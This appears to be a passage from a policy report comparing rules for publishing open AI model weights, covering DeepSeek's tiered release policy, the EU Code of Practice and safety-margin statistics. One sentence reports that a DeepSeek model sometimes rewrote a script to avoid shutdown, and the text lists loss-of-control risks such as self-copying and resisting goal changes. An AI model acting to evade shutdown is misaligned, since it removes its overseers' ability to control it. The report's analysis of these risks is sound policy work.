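Toner lists preparations for AI-assisted biological attacks: screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for new diseases, and developing vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against many related viruses. A government could buy masks within a typical lag of several months, but nobody knows how long a universal flu vaccine would take to develop. Even the COVID-19 vaccines, which targeted a virus that scientists had already identified, took about eleven months from the publication of the genome to the first authorisations, and that was exceptionally fast.

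Partial protection also helps less in biology than in software. A patch on 93% of servers limits attackers to the other 7%. But if 93% of DNA suppliers screen their orders, an attacker can look for one that doesn't, and a contagious virus made with its DNA could infect people everywhere. Software owners can also fix a flaw after the first attack and restore their files from backups, while a pandemic keeps spreading after it is discovered.

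Publishing the weights also means the company can no longer notice when someone asks the model for help with a weapon, as the Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* warns. A delay postpones that loss but does not replace the company's monitoring.

Better models could help defenders to some extent. Toner mentions that a newer model's biomedical knowledge might be used to develop vaccines against viruses that an older model could help design. She thinks this may work in some cases but doesn't rely on it. Someone still has to test the vaccine, manufacture it and persuade people to take it, and AI speeds up only parts of that work. Ryan Greenblatt expects the biological risk from a given model to grow as science advances. If he is right, an older model may be more dangerous to publish after a wait than before it.

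Toner also excludes loss of control from her argument, because people have long experience of adapting to the misuse of new tools but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves. Scams, deepfakes and election manipulation are closer to ordinary misuse. Bernardi and colleagues suggest labelling where media came from, teaching the public to recognise manipulation and criminalising some harmful uses. These measures don't require early access to a frontier model, but they may take years, since societies needed decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

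A delay of several months can help most with software that has an active owner and updates automatically, provided the owner gets a capable model first. It helps much less with industrial equipment that people rarely patch. In biology, a company that publishes an older model after a year's wait should be able to name a protection introduced during that year, such as screening by nearly every DNA supplier, and show that it would stop the kind of attack the model makes easier.

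## Release rules that combine both tests

Several rules written in 2025 and 2026 combine a lag test with an absolute threshold to avoid the faults of using either alone. A lag rule eventually permits the release of every capability the frontier reaches. A fixed threshold can keep a model closed long after people can download something equally dangerous. DeepSeek's rule is the most detailed. DeepSeek compares a model with its rivals to decide how closely to examine it, then applies an absolute standard to decide whether to publish the most capable models.

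### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek posted a 12-page summary of its policy on severe AI risks. According to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), it had taken the document down by the next day, though users had already saved copies. DeepSeek may therefore still change the policy.

The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Manipulation means persuading or deceiving large numbers of people, or a few very influential ones. Loss of control includes a model copying itself, resisting changes to its goals, and seeking power (赵, 2026, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*).

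TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek grades a model separately in each field and ignores its overall ranking. A model with a mediocre average can therefore face strict review for an unusual skill in biology. DeepSeek bases the grade on how the model compares with the strongest open model and the leading closed models.

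| Tier | Position in the field | What DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Routine safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with the strongest open model or above it, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, strict mitigations, a test without server guardrails, and committee approval |
| L3 | Level with the leading closed models or above them | Red-line analysis that shows a recorded safety margin, and committee approval |

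A *red line* is a limit on risk that doesn't depend on rival models. DeepSeek takes five from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Each describes a situation by specifying where the model operates, who or what poses the threat, and what the model enables them to do. A red line is therefore closer to a risk threshold than to a passing score on a test.

The L2 conditions suit open weights fairly well. According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), DeepSeek must prefer mitigations that still work after release and must consider releasing the model in stages. For example, a model that never learned a dangerous skill still lacks it after download, until someone trains it in. For the same reason, Alibaba and Tencent recently announced that they will weaken their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

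The accounts differ on which models DeepSeek has to test without its server guardrails. 程 lists this test only under L2, while *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that it applies to every model intended for open release. 刘's account makes more sense, because guardrails could change a model's tier. Suppose a model scores 50 without guardrails and 30 with them, and the strongest open model scores 45. A test with guardrails would put the model in L1 when it belongs in L2 or above.

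Even the unguarded test may leave a model's trained refusals in place, which can give a capable model a low score. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, refusals alone made gpt-oss look incapable. DeepSeek's evaluators have to consider what a model can do separately from what it tends to do, so a careful team would train the refusals away before measuring capability.

An ethics committee of at least seven people, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, approves open releases at L2 and L3. It can invite outside experts when necessary. ChinaTechNews reports that the people who evaluate a model must be organisationally independent of those who manage its release. The committee is less independent, since some of its members work on the products that a release would promote. 刘 doubts that outsiders can yet tell whether companies will keep such promises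 when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

### No red-line analysis at L1

Most older models are weaker than the best open one, so L1 matters most for them. 观察者网 reports that L1 models go through routine assessment and that red-line analysis begins at L2. 程 also lists this analysis only for the two higher tiers.

At first this omission does no harm. While every open model is below a red line, any model above the line must also be above every open model, so it is L2 or L3 and DeepSeek has to do the analysis. This holds even if models improve in small steps. On the invented scale from earlier, where the line is 40, a model scoring 41 may be only 3 points ahead of the best open model, but DeepSeek still has to check it against the line. A developer that followed this policy would catch the first crossing that a purely relative rule would miss.

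The problem arises when another developer openly releases a model above the red line. Suppose DeepSeek has a model scoring 43, the best open model scores 38, and the leading closed models score 60. DeepSeek's model is L2, and DeepSeek keeps it closed because the red-line analysis puts it 3 points over the line. A month later, a rival openly releases a model scoring 45. DeepSeek's model is now L1, so DeepSeek can publish it after a routine assessment, even though it is still 3 points over the line.

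The one remaining check is that DeepSeek will not go ahead, at any tier, with a release whose remaining risk it considers unacceptable. This could block the release of the model that scores 43, but at L1 nobody has to compare the model with the red line before deciding what risk is acceptable. DeepSeek's risk estimates must also record severity, likelihood, uncertainty and its sources, marginal contribution, and cumulative contribution. This model's marginal contribution would look close to zero, and although its cumulative contribution would look larger, the policy sets no limit on it.

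The L1 exemption is often reasonable for deliberate misuse, since a weaker model usually adds little risk when a stronger one is already open. It is much harder to defend for loss of control, because a stronger open model doesn't remove the risk from the weaker one. Based on Concordia AI's results, DeepSeek's V4-Pro would probably be L1 in every field, yet it sometimes rewrote a script to avoid being shut down.

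DeepSeek could fix most of this with one extra analysis each time the strongest open model changes. If that model is below the red line in a field, weaker models should be too, and L1 can stay as it is. If it is above the line, DeepSeek would also do a red-line analysis for L1 models. It could still publish an L1 model that is over the line on the grounds that the model adds little risk, but it would have to admit that the line had been crossed.

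The tiers also assume that the leading closed models are ahead of the best open one, which isn't true of every skill. By Z.ai's figures, its open GLM-5.3 slightly outscored Anthropic's closed Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities. A model scoring between them on that test would be below the strongest open model, which makes it L1, and above a leading closed one, which could make it L3. Cyber skill covers more than one benchmark, so DeepSeek may seldom face this conflict. But the two tiers have very different requirements, and applying the stricter one would be safer.

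### Two comparisons in the EU code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, and developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter, published in July 2025, covers models that could cause large-scale harm. Two of its provisions compare one model with another, but neither gives a developer permission to publish weights.

Developers who sign the chapter must protect their models against theft, leaks and unauthorised access. They are exempt for any model that is less capable than at least one model people can already download. The reasoning is the same as in the relative argument, since a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than a free one. The commitment also ends once the developer publishes the model's weights.

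The exemption covers only security, so a developer still has to assess an exempt model's risks, decide whether they are acceptable and report serious incidents. But if the exemption leads a developer to stop protecting an old model, someone could steal the weights and post them online. The model would then be public even though the developer never decided to release it.

The exemption also refers to a model's capabilities in general, not by field, so it is unclear whether it covers a model that is weaker than an open rival at nearly everything but much better at biology. A developer that compared average scores might claim the exemption. A developer that required the rival to be better in every hazardous field would keep protecting the model, which seems the more sensible reading given what a thief could do with it.

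The other provision lets a developer do less testing if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a *safe reference model*. The developer can claim this separately for each type of risk. The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter came out or have passed the code's full risk assessment. The developer must also know enough about how the reference model works and have no good reason to think the reference model's risk is unacceptable.

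The new model can't create a materially different route to harm, and it must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also know of no difference in capabilities, safeguards or the way people can use the model that would foreseeably increase the risk. If the model qualifies, the developer can release it without the independent outside evaluation that the code otherwise expects, but must still decide whether the overall risk is acceptable.

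This comparison avoids the main fault in DeepSeek's L1, because a careless rival's published model doesn't count as a safe reference merely by being available. It is also little help to a company that wants to publish its old flagship. The company might choose the API version of that model as the reference, since the benchmark scores would be identical. But the downloaded version would lack the API's safeguards, which would foreseeably increase the risk of misuse.

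A reference can also lose its status, for example if new evidence shows that it was more dangerous than anyone thought. The developer then has six months to find another reference or complete the testing it skipped. This works for a model on the developer's servers, but it comes too late if the weights have already been published.

### Two proposals from 2026

*Beyond the Binary*, published in February 2026, proposes tiers of access based on a model's assessed risk and on how well its developer has demonstrated that it is safe. A developer could open a model partly, or in stages, instead of choosing between a closed API and a free download. The tiers don't depend on a model's age or its rank among other models, so the proposal is closer to the absolute test, although a risk assessor can consider existing open models when estimating how much harm a release would do.

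The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November, gives rank a much larger role. It requires the heaviest review for models that exceed the closed frontier and assumes that models pose minimal risk if they only replicate cheap and accessible capabilities. This saves effort on the many weak models that developers publish each year. But it has the same defect as a lag rule, because the review of older flagships can get lighter as the frontier advances.

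Both the November framework and DeepSeek's policy use the closed frontier to make reviews stricter for the best models. DeepSeek also uses the strongest open model as a lower boundary. A model well behind the closed frontier avoids the heaviest scrutiny under the November framework, but DeepSeek's policy requires a red-line analysis if the model would become the best open one in any hazardous field.

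### One older flagship under every rule

Suppose a company launched its flagship model in December 2024 and now, two years later, wants to publish the weights. At launch, it was the best model in the world in general ability and in biology, but it was never good at cyberattacks. The scores below are invented.

| | General ability | Biology | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older flagship | 52 | 62 | 25 |
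| Best open model | 50 | 60 | 65 |
| Closed frontier | 85 | 80 | 85 |
| Absolute threshold | None | 65 | 75 |

Open models have recently trailed the frontier by well under a year, so a two-year-old model would rarely be ahead of the best open one in general ability. An old model with an unusual strength in biology is easier to imagine, such as one trained on a lot of laboratory data. The model in this example is 2 points ahead of the best open model in biology and 3 points below the threshold. For simplicity, we assume that it is weaker than open models at manipulation and poses little risk of loss of control.

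The table shows the result of each rule before and after a rival openly releases a model that scores 68 in biology, 3 points above the threshold, and beats the flagship at everything else. For DeepSeek's policy, the threshold stands in for the red line.

| Rule | Result today | Result after the rival's release |
|---|---|---|
| Publish when 12 months old | Publish | Publish |
| Publish when 12 months behind the frontier | Publish | Publish |
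| Publish if at most 3 points above the best open model | Publish | Publish |
| Publish only if below the best open model in every field | Keep closed | Publish |
| Fixed threshold, no safety margin | Publish | Publish |
| Fixed threshold, 5-point safety margin | Keep closed | Keep closed |
| DeepSeek's policy | L2 in biology: red-line analysis and committee approval | L1: routine assessment |
| EU security exemption | Keep protecting the weights | No protection required |
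| EU "similarly safe or safer" | Full evaluation | Full evaluation |
| *Beyond the Binary* | Depends on demonstrated safety | Depends on demonstrated safety |
| November framework | Less than the most intensive review | Possibly minimal risk |

The two EU rows show what the developer must do, not whether it may publish. The calendar and lag rules both permit release because the flagship is 24 months old and, having been the best in the world at launch, is also 24 months behind. Neither rule uses the biology score, so both would permit release even if the flagship scored 79.

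The rule that allows a 3-point lead and the rule that allows none are both relative tests with the same baseline, but they give opposite results today because the flagship leads by 2 points in biology. Tests of this kind have errors at least that large, so the flagship could pass the stricter rule on a second run. After the rival's release, it passes the stricter rule with 6 points to spare.

Under DeepSeek's policy, the flagship needs only routine assessment for cyberattacks, where it is 40 points behind the best open model. In biology it is L2, so the company would have to do the red-line analysis, apply mitigations that survive release, test the model without guardrails and get the committee's approval.

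Suppose the analysis finds the flagship below the red line and the committee approves its release. The best open score in biology then rises from 60 to 62. If users later give the flagship better tools and raise its real performance to 66, it will be over the line despite having passed the analysis. Unlike L3, the L2 conditions that 程 describes don't require a recorded safety margin, but the committee could insist on one anyway.

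If the rival publishes first, the flagship falls to L1 in biology, and DeepSeek no longer has to do the analysis that might have revealed how close the flagship was to the threshold. Publishing it may then add little harm, but L1 doesn't require DeepSeek to check whether misusers would choose the better model.

Under the EU code, the developer can stop protecting its flagship against theft because the flagship is now inferior to the rival's downloadable model. But the rival's model can't serve as the safe reference, because there is good reason to think its biological risk is unacceptable, so the developer must still do the full evaluation, including outside testing, before releasing the flagship.

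Only the rules based entirely on the model's own risk give the same answer for a good reason before and after the rival's release. Under *Beyond the Binary*, the answer depends on how the assessor treats existing models. The fixed threshold's answer depends on the margin, because the flagship scores 62 against a limit of 65. The company can publish it if no margin is required, but must keep it closed if the required margin is 5 points.

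### How large the safety margin should be

DeepSeek requires a documented margin at L3 but sets no minimum size. The decision relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits. ChinaTechNews reports that the company doesn't promise to publish its full analysis. Future model cards should at least summarise the test results and the reasons for release. An outsider could then learn that the margin was sufficient but not whether it was 1 point or 20. 程 lists quantifying the margin among the problems the whole industry still has to solve.

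The EU code describes in more detail what a margin has to cover. Developers must allow for improvements in capability after the assessment, abilities that their tests failed to draw out, and safeguards that people get round. These are close to the two parts of the margin defined earlier, what the testers missed (e) and what users will add later (g). The code doesn't specify how many points, or how much probability, to allow for each.

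Part of the margin follows from ordinary statistics. Suppose repeated tests of the older flagship in biology give an average of 62, with a standard error of 2 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the tests aren't biased, the margin needed for measurement error alone is

margin = z × standard error,

where z depends on how large a chance of being over the line the developer will accept.

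| Accepted chance that the true score is over the line | z | Margin needed | Highest measured score allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 2.6 | 62.4 |
| 5% | 1.64 | 3.3 | 61.7 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 4.7 | 60.3 |

The flagship passes if the company accepts a 10% chance and fails if it accepts only 5%. DeepSeek's policy doesn't specify an acceptable chance, so two committees could apply it to the same results and make opposite decisions. Running four times as many independent tests would reduce the standard error to 1 point, and the flagship would then pass at every level in the table.

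More tests can't measure how much users will improve a model later. If better tools and fine-tuning raised the flagship's performance by 3 points over the following years, it would reach the threshold even if the original score were exactly right. A developer could estimate this gain by retesting its older models with current tools and recording how far each score had risen since launch. If five retired models had gained between 4 and 9 points in their first two years after release, a margin of 3 would be hard to justify for the next one. These figures are invented, but a company with several generations of closed models could produce real ones.

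A closed model's past gains may underestimate what it could gain after open release, because nobody outside the company could modify it freely. Tests on models that are already open would fill some of this gap. A developer could set the margin by taking the largest gain found for comparable open models and adding an allowance for methods not yet invented. The allowance would be a judgement, but readers would know how much of the margin came from data.

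DeepSeek's policy requires the recorded margin only at L3, where a model matches the leading closed ones. This makes some sense, because people understand a new capability less well and defenders have had less time to prepare. But much of the margin covers changes after publication, which don't depend on rank. An L2 model 3 points below a red line needs as much room for fine-tuning as an L3 model at the same distance, and so does an L1 model if a stronger open rival is over the line.

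The unit of comparison is also unsettled. 观察者网 describes DeepSeek's tiers as comparisons of benchmark performance, while 程 describes L1 as a comparison of risk. The red lines concern threats in particular settings, so a 3-point gap on a biology test can't be converted directly into a distance from a red line. An increase from 62 to 65 might mean that the model gives a novice slightly better explanations, or that it can now fix the one laboratory mistake that used to stop every attempt. To find out which, a developer would need uplift trials with people, and would then have to state the margin as a change in the participants' success rate.
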